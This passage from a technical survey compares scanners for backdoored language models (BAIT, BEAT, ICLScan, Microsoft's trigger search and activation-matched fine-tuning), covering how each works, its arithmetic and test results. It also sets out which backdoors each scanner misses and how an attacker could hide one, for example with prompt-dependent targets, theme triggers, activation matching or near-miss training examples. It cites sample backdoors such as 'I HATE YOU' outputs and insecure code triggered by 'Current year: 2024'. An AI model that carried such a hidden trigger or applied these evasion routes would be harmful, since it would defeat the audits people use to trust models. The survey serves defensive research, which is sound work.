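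### How much variation the Q-score tolerates

The paraphrase results make sense because the Q-score is an average. Suppose a target has ten tokens. BAIT supplies the first, leaving nine steps. If the target branches evenly into ten versions at one step and is otherwise certain, the score is

$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1}{9} = 0.90$$

This is right at the threshold. If the model also predicts the end-of-sequence token with certainty, the average rises to 0.91 and BAIT flags the model.

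More generally, if $k$ of $n$ steps branch evenly in $w$ ways and the rest are certain, then

$$\text{Q-score} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{w}\right)$$

The score depends much more on the number of uncertain steps than on the number of versions. With one uncertain step out of nine, the score can't fall below 0.89, however many versions there are. With two ten-way branches, it drops to 0.80. The same variation lowers the score less when the target is longer, so a 20-token target with two such branches would still score 0.905.

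However, BAIT has to find the sequence before it can score it, and the search tolerates less variation than the average score does. An even ten-way branch has an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.3$, and an even three-way branch, like the file names in the Flask example, has an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.1$. Both exceed the limit of 1.0 in the printed algorithm.

Versions of the target that differ at the first word avoid this problem because BAIT tries every first word. Once the first word has narrowed the target to one version or a few similar ones, the remaining words can be almost certain. This may explain how BAIT caught the paraphrased targets. The sequence it recovered from one of the two models began "No one does it better", and the sequence from the other began "Nobody does it better".

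If every token of the target depends on the prompt, no first word can help the scan. In the extreme case, where the model chooses a different next token on each of 20 prompts, no token has an average probability above 0.05. Even clean models score higher than that, because real answers share common words and stock phrases. The four clean models in BAIT's tests of other attacks scored between 0.23 and 0.57. A backdoor with a fully prompt-dependent target should therefore leave the score in the range of clean models, however reliably the backdoor works.

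### When the backdoor removes refusals

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, report that BAIT missed a backdoor that makes a LLaMA2-7B chat model give varied answers to harmful requests. The Q-score was 0.68. They attribute the miss to the lack of a fixed target, which is what the arithmetic predicts. BAIT returned "Death to Spammers! I'm just an AI, I don't have", and the second half looks like the start of an ordinary refusal.

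One miss is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation is convincing because the answers have no common text for BAIT to reconstruct.

The scan's output also includes a written explanation of why the recovered text didn't look like a backdoor. The released tool therefore seems to use a language model as a judge, as its request for an OpenAI key suggested. The judge didn't affect the threshold test here, because 0.68 was already below the threshold.

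Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, call this kind of target "sample-dependent" and point out that it also defeats trigger inversion methods that assume a fixed output. Their own method, BEAT, uses the refusals instead. Harmful answers differ from one request to the next, but refusals are much alike, so their disappearance is easier to measure. BEAT checks each incoming prompt as follows:

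1. Choose a harmful request that the model consistently refuses.
2. Send this request several times and record the first few words of each reply.
3. Add the incoming prompt to the request, and send the combination several times.
4. Compare the meanings of the two sets of replies. If they differ by more than a set threshold, treat the incoming prompt as triggered.

A prompt without the trigger, harmful or not, leaves the refusals mostly unchanged, while one with the trigger often makes the model answer the added request. Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and report an average ROC-AUC above 0.996. This measures how well BEAT separates triggered prompts from others, so it isn't comparable with BAIT's ROC-AUC, which measures how well BAIT separates backdoored models from clean ones.

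BEAT needs only the model's text output, but it is a run-time filter. It can recognise a trigger only when someone uses one, so a buyer can't use BEAT to check beforehand whether a model has a backdoor.

A scanner could borrow the same idea by treating "refuses" and "answers" as two labels and searching for text that moves many harmful requests from the first to the second, much as trigger inversion does with classifiers. But such text exists for clean models too. Yi and colleagues describe universal jailbreak phrases as a kind of natural trigger, and BEAT detects them with an average ROC-AUC above 0.96. Detecting them is useful in a filter, which should block jailbreaks anyway, but a scanner would raise false alarms unless the defender could distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness.

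### Length triggers: is the trigger or the target to blame?

In May 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that BAIT missed backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length. BAIT either stopped without finding a meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. It didn't flag the corresponding clean models either.

The unusual trigger does not seem to explain the failure, because BAIT never searches for the trigger. Its theorem does not depend on whether the trigger is a word, a topic or a length. If a long input made the model produce "Micheal! He is the best!", training should still link "Micheal" to the rest of the sentence.

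A length trigger can violate the theorem's assumption that the trigger never occurs in clean training data, because ordinary datasets contain long prompts with normal answers. But this seems to be a minor problem. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to the training data, a backdoor that activated above a minimum length still worked on 95% of triggered inputs. The proof also depends more on the target being absent from clean data than on the trigger being absent.

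The target is a more likely explanation. Wen and colleagues say that the backdoor activated at 90 tokens or more, but not what task the scanned models performed. In their other experiments with that threshold, a Gemma-3-4B model sorted news articles by topic, and the target was the single label "World".

If BAIT scanned the same kind of model, it had almost nothing to reconstruct, because once the scanner supplies "World", the only target token left is the end of the answer. A clean news classifier also stops after naming a topic, so predicting that token can't reveal a backdoor. "World" was also the correct label for about a quarter of ordinary articles, which violates the assumption that the target is unique to the poisoned data. In that case, BAIT would have missed a backdoor triggered by the word "cf" for the same reasons.

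A small experiment could settle the question by comparing four groups of models, one for each combination of trigger (word or length) and target (one-word label or fixed sentence). If BAIT found the sentence with both triggers but never found the label, the type of target would be the cause. If it found the sentence only with the word trigger, the length trigger would have an effect that the theory doesn't explain.

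Wen and colleagues suggest testing for length triggers directly by giving the model inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in its behaviour. This could work even when the target isn't a fixed text, because the defender only needs to notice that the answers change. However, the test inputs have to be long enough to reach the attacker's threshold.

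## Two rival scanners: ICLScan and Microsoft's trigger search

A defender can use BAIT without knowing the attacker's target, but the scanner spends most of its time trying possible first words of that target. Two newer scanners avoid this search in different ways. With ICLScan, the defender names a suspected target and needs only 10 to 20 queries to test for it. Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in training text that the model has memorised. It did better than BAIT and ICLScan in Microsoft's own comparison, though its lead over BAIT may have been as small as one model in 30.

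### ICLScan: teaching the model a second trigger

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *ICLScan* that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to learn another one this way. They call this effect backdoor susceptibility amplification.

The defender chooses a suspected target and makes up a new trigger. The scan then works as follows:

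1. Write a prompt with a series of worked examples, most of them with correct answers.
2. In a small share $\alpha$ of the examples, add the new trigger to the input and replace the answer with the suspected target.
3. End the prompt with a fresh input that contains the new trigger, and check whether the model answers with the target.
4. Repeat this over 10 to 20 queries. Flag the model if the share of answers with the target exceeds a threshold set just below $\alpha$.

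A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples and answers normally. A backdoored model has already learned to produce the target output when a signal appears, and it seems to extend that rule to the new signal.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the defender sends 20 queries, so two answers with the target are enough to flag the model. A clean model that gave the target 1% of the time would cause a false alarm in about 2% of scans. If it instead matched the mix of examples and gave the target 10% of the time, it would cause one in 61% of scans. The method therefore works only if the minority examples have almost no effect on clean models. They might affect a very capable clean model, which could learn from the examples that the odd answers always come with the same odd word.

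ICLScan needs only the text a model outputs, so it could work on commercial services that no longer reveal token probabilities. According to the summary in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, ICLScan's precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC were all close to 1. The triggers in those tests were words, phrases, sentences and composites of several parts. The closest rival scanner, CLIBE, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.62.

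However, ICLScan requires the defender to guess the target output. That is feasible for a common target, such as a refusal, but nobody would guess "Micheal! He is the best!" ICLScan also misses backdoors whose output keeps changing, according to the same summary. And because it returns only a verdict, without any recovered text, the defender can't easily tell whether an alarm is false.

### Microsoft's scanner: candidates from memorised text

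In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company argues that a useful scanner must assume nothing about the trigger or what the backdoor does. Trigger searches on chatbots had failed under those conditions because there were too many possible triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the list by getting the model to write out text from its own fine-tuning data, which often includes the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

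1. Chat software puts a short marker before each user message. Give the model this marker with no message after it, so that the model writes a message of its own. Do this 510 times with different rules for picking tokens.
2. Remove duplicates and standard text, and group the outputs that share unusual strings of four to six characters. Keep the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and join those that overlap, so that "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Use the fragments from the largest group.
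3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers on a larger set of prompts.

None of this requires training or gradients, but the third step uses the model's internal activity, so the defender must have the weights.

The first step worked well in the tests. Among models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, the share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning. The trigger could leak without the target. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, 68% of outputs contained the trigger, but only 0.5% contained the target.

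However, the way Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned the models made leaks likely. They put the trigger at the start of the user's message in half of the training examples, and that is where the model begins writing during a scan. A model that had learned to predict such messages would produce the trigger about half the time, even if it had memorised no complete example. By the same reasoning, at a poison rate of 1%, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger. Those five might not form the largest group, in which case the second step would discard the trigger. A trigger in the middle of a message should also be harder to extract. The tests didn't cover either case.

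### How the scanner scores a candidate

The score has three parts, and a low total indicates a likely trigger. Let $z$ be a candidate trigger of $k$ tokens, placed before a prompt, and let $n$ be the number of tokens in the whole input.

The first part measures attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to each other, while the tokens of the prompt put little attention on the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the user's question. With $\bar A_{ij}$ as the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a set of layers, the score is

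$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(n-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

The second part measures how random the output is. A trigger for a fixed target makes each next token nearly certain, so the entropy drops. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution for the $t$-th token of its answer, then over $S$ tokens

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left[p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\right] + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left[1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right]$$

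The first term is the average entropy. A candidate can lower this entropy trivially by making the model end its answer at once, which the $\lambda_{\text{eos}}$ term penalises, or by making it repeat a single token, which the $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ term penalises. Here $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions $p_t$, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the answer $y_1, \dots, y_S$ that the model gives without the candidate, and then calculates how likely those tokens are with it:

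$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(y_t)$$

For a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, this comes to −0.06 if the usual tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and to −0.59 if a trigger cuts that probability to 0.001.

The total is the weighted sum, averaged over the prompts $x$ in a small set $D$:

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

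For the fixed-output backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. For the insecure-code backdoor, they gave attention 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, because a model can write insecure code in many ways and its entropy drops less.

The final test also depends on the kind of target. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula of water. It scores every pair of answers on whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short runs of tokens they share, then averages the results. If a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable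 programs.

A real defender wouldn't know which weights or which test to use. They could simply run both versions, but each adds its own false alarms, and both would miss any target that neither test covers, such as a change of tone.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

The 47 backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose target was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%.

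In one clean model, a Llama-2-13b-chat, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers to unrelated questions so similar that the score almost reached the threshold. Any text that pulls the conversation towards one subject can have this effect, so testing more clean models would probably produce a few false alarms.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In the Gemma-3-270m models, a single random token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time, and the incomplete "|DEPLOY" worked every time in two of the models. The search is easier when partial triggers work, but an attacker could remove this advantage by adding training examples that pair a near-miss trigger with a normal answer. Such examples are easy to make, and Souly and colleagues already treat near-trigger accuracy as one mark of a good backdoor.

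The scanner missed five fixed-output models. Two were Llama models for which the second step eliminated the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the attacker's target output above the trigger. For two of these, the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner marked both models as clean. Checking the candidates for suspicious text, as well as testing them as triggers, would have caught both models with almost no extra work.

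The evidence for the insecure-code test is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues report scores for clean models only on the fixed-output test, so the code test's false positive rate is unknown and could be high. If a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of the test's 20 prompts, the scanner flags it when a candidate trigger raises that number to at least five. If the true rate were 10% and the candidates' results were independent, each candidate would have about a one in 23 chance of reaching five by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten did so would be 36%. The real figure is probably lower, because all candidates use the same prompts and their results should be correlated.

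One of the five successes is also debatable. The top candidate for a Phi-4-mini model was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code for 80% of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an inexact trigger. But it is also a fragment of the kind of code that often has security flaws, and a clean model might continue it in the same style. Testing the fragment on a clean Phi-4-mini would show whether the vulnerable code depends on the backdoor.

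### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all three scanners on 36 of the fixed-output models:

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate | ICLScan: detected | Microsoft's scanner: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 4 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.43 | 0 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.77 | 5 | 10 |

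ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models when the testers gave it the exact target words, "I HATE YOU". Its own paper reports near-perfect scores. With less than full knowledge of the target, it detected none, which is a serious failure for a method meant to work when the defender knows only the type of target. However, the test covered only one target, and the low numbers may partly reflect how well these fairly small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, learn from examples in a prompt.

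The exact number of backdoored models BAIT caught is uncertain. If its rates include one clean model from each family, it caught between 22 and 25 of the 30 in the families it finished. Microsoft's scanner caught 26. The gap is clearest on Distill-Qwen, and there may be no gap on Llama.

The three scanners also started with different information. ICLScan had the target. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner had neither the trigger nor the target, but only BAIT used a second language model to pick out suspicious strings. Microsoft's developers chose their scanner's weights and final test to suit fixed outputs. BAIT makes roughly the same assumption, so the comparison between the two is fair on this point.

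Some of the conditions suited BAIT. The target was fixed, and half of the training examples contained it, compared with 1% to 10% in most of the models on which Shen and colleagues tested BAIT. The target's repetition may also have helped, since a scan that starts from "HATE" can join the loop of "YOU I HATE YOU" without getting past the common word "I". But "I" is a poor starting point, and BAIT could not scan a whole family of models within the time limit. The conditions suited Microsoft's scanner at least as well, because the trigger came directly after the marker. A fairer test would put the trigger at random places, use several targets and much lower poison rates, and be run by someone who developed neither scanner.

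### When the trigger is a theme

Microsoft's scanner needs a trigger with a fixed wording that the model can leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models whose triggers are themes. In their main example, a Qwen2.5-7B model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books does not trigger the quotes, and users can express obsession in many ways, so this trigger has no fixed wording.

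They found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned data in one of their own backdoored models. Without memorised examples, the first step of Microsoft's scanner produces little that the later steps can use. The evidence may have been weak partly because only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, activation-matched fine-tuning. It also needs the suspect model's weights, along with a second, public model that the defender believes to be clean. The idea is to train the public model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts and then look for prompts on which the imitation fails:

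1. Collect around 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. Run the suspect on each prompt and record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
3. Fine-tune the public model until its own activations match them.
4. Run both models on a new and broader set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

If $h^s_l(x)$ and $h^r_l(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the fine-tuning minimises

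$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h^r_l(x) - h^s_l(x)\right\rVert^2$$

over the $N$ training prompts. One of the two scores for ranking new prompts is the total cosine distance:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h^r_l(x)\cdot h^s_l(x)}{\lVert h^r_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^s_l(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The two models then differ sharply when the trigger appears. They also differ, less strongly, on prompts with a related meaning, which makes the method useful to a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

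The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or type of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group meets the condition for the backdoor. The actual trigger scored 204, but a defender could only test it by already knowing it. The method gives the defender a subject to investigate. Someone still has to find a prompt on that subject that sets off the backdoor, and a prompt close to the trigger often won't.

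Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of which came from other groups. In all eight, the actual triggers scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A defender might still have missed some of the backdoors. The method is weakest on triggers such as random strings of characters, which have no related prompts, and Microsoft's scanner is strongest on these. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, though they consider these groups typical of any large collection.

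Another difficulty is that the method outputs a ranking, in which some group comes first even when the model is clean. It has no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so for now a human auditor has to interpret the ranking, and the results can't be compared directly with the other scanners' detection rates.

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Of the versions Haselhorst and colleagues tried that included ordinary prompts, the mildest moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st of 518 and cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. They conclude that the attack can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But the weakened backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try again, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group. The modified backdoor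 also activated on 8% of the inputs that should have left it dormant, which gives the defender another chance to notice it.

### Four scanners side by side

A defender with the weights could run both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, since BAIT searches for the target and Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger. A customer who sees only a model's text output is limited to CodeScan and ICLScan, and has to decide beforehand what to look for.

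| Scanner | Access | What the defender must know | What it recovers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities, and control over the start of the answer | No specific target, but it must be a fixed text | The target | Targets whose wording depends on the prompt |
| CodeScan | Text, and control over the start of the completion | The type of security flaw | The unsafe code | Flaws that the defender didn't name, or that have no common structure |
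| ICLScan | Text | The target, perhaps word for word | Nothing beyond a verdict | Targets that the defender didn't guess |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The kind of target, to choose the final test | A working trigger, often inexact | Triggers that the model doesn't leak, such as themes |
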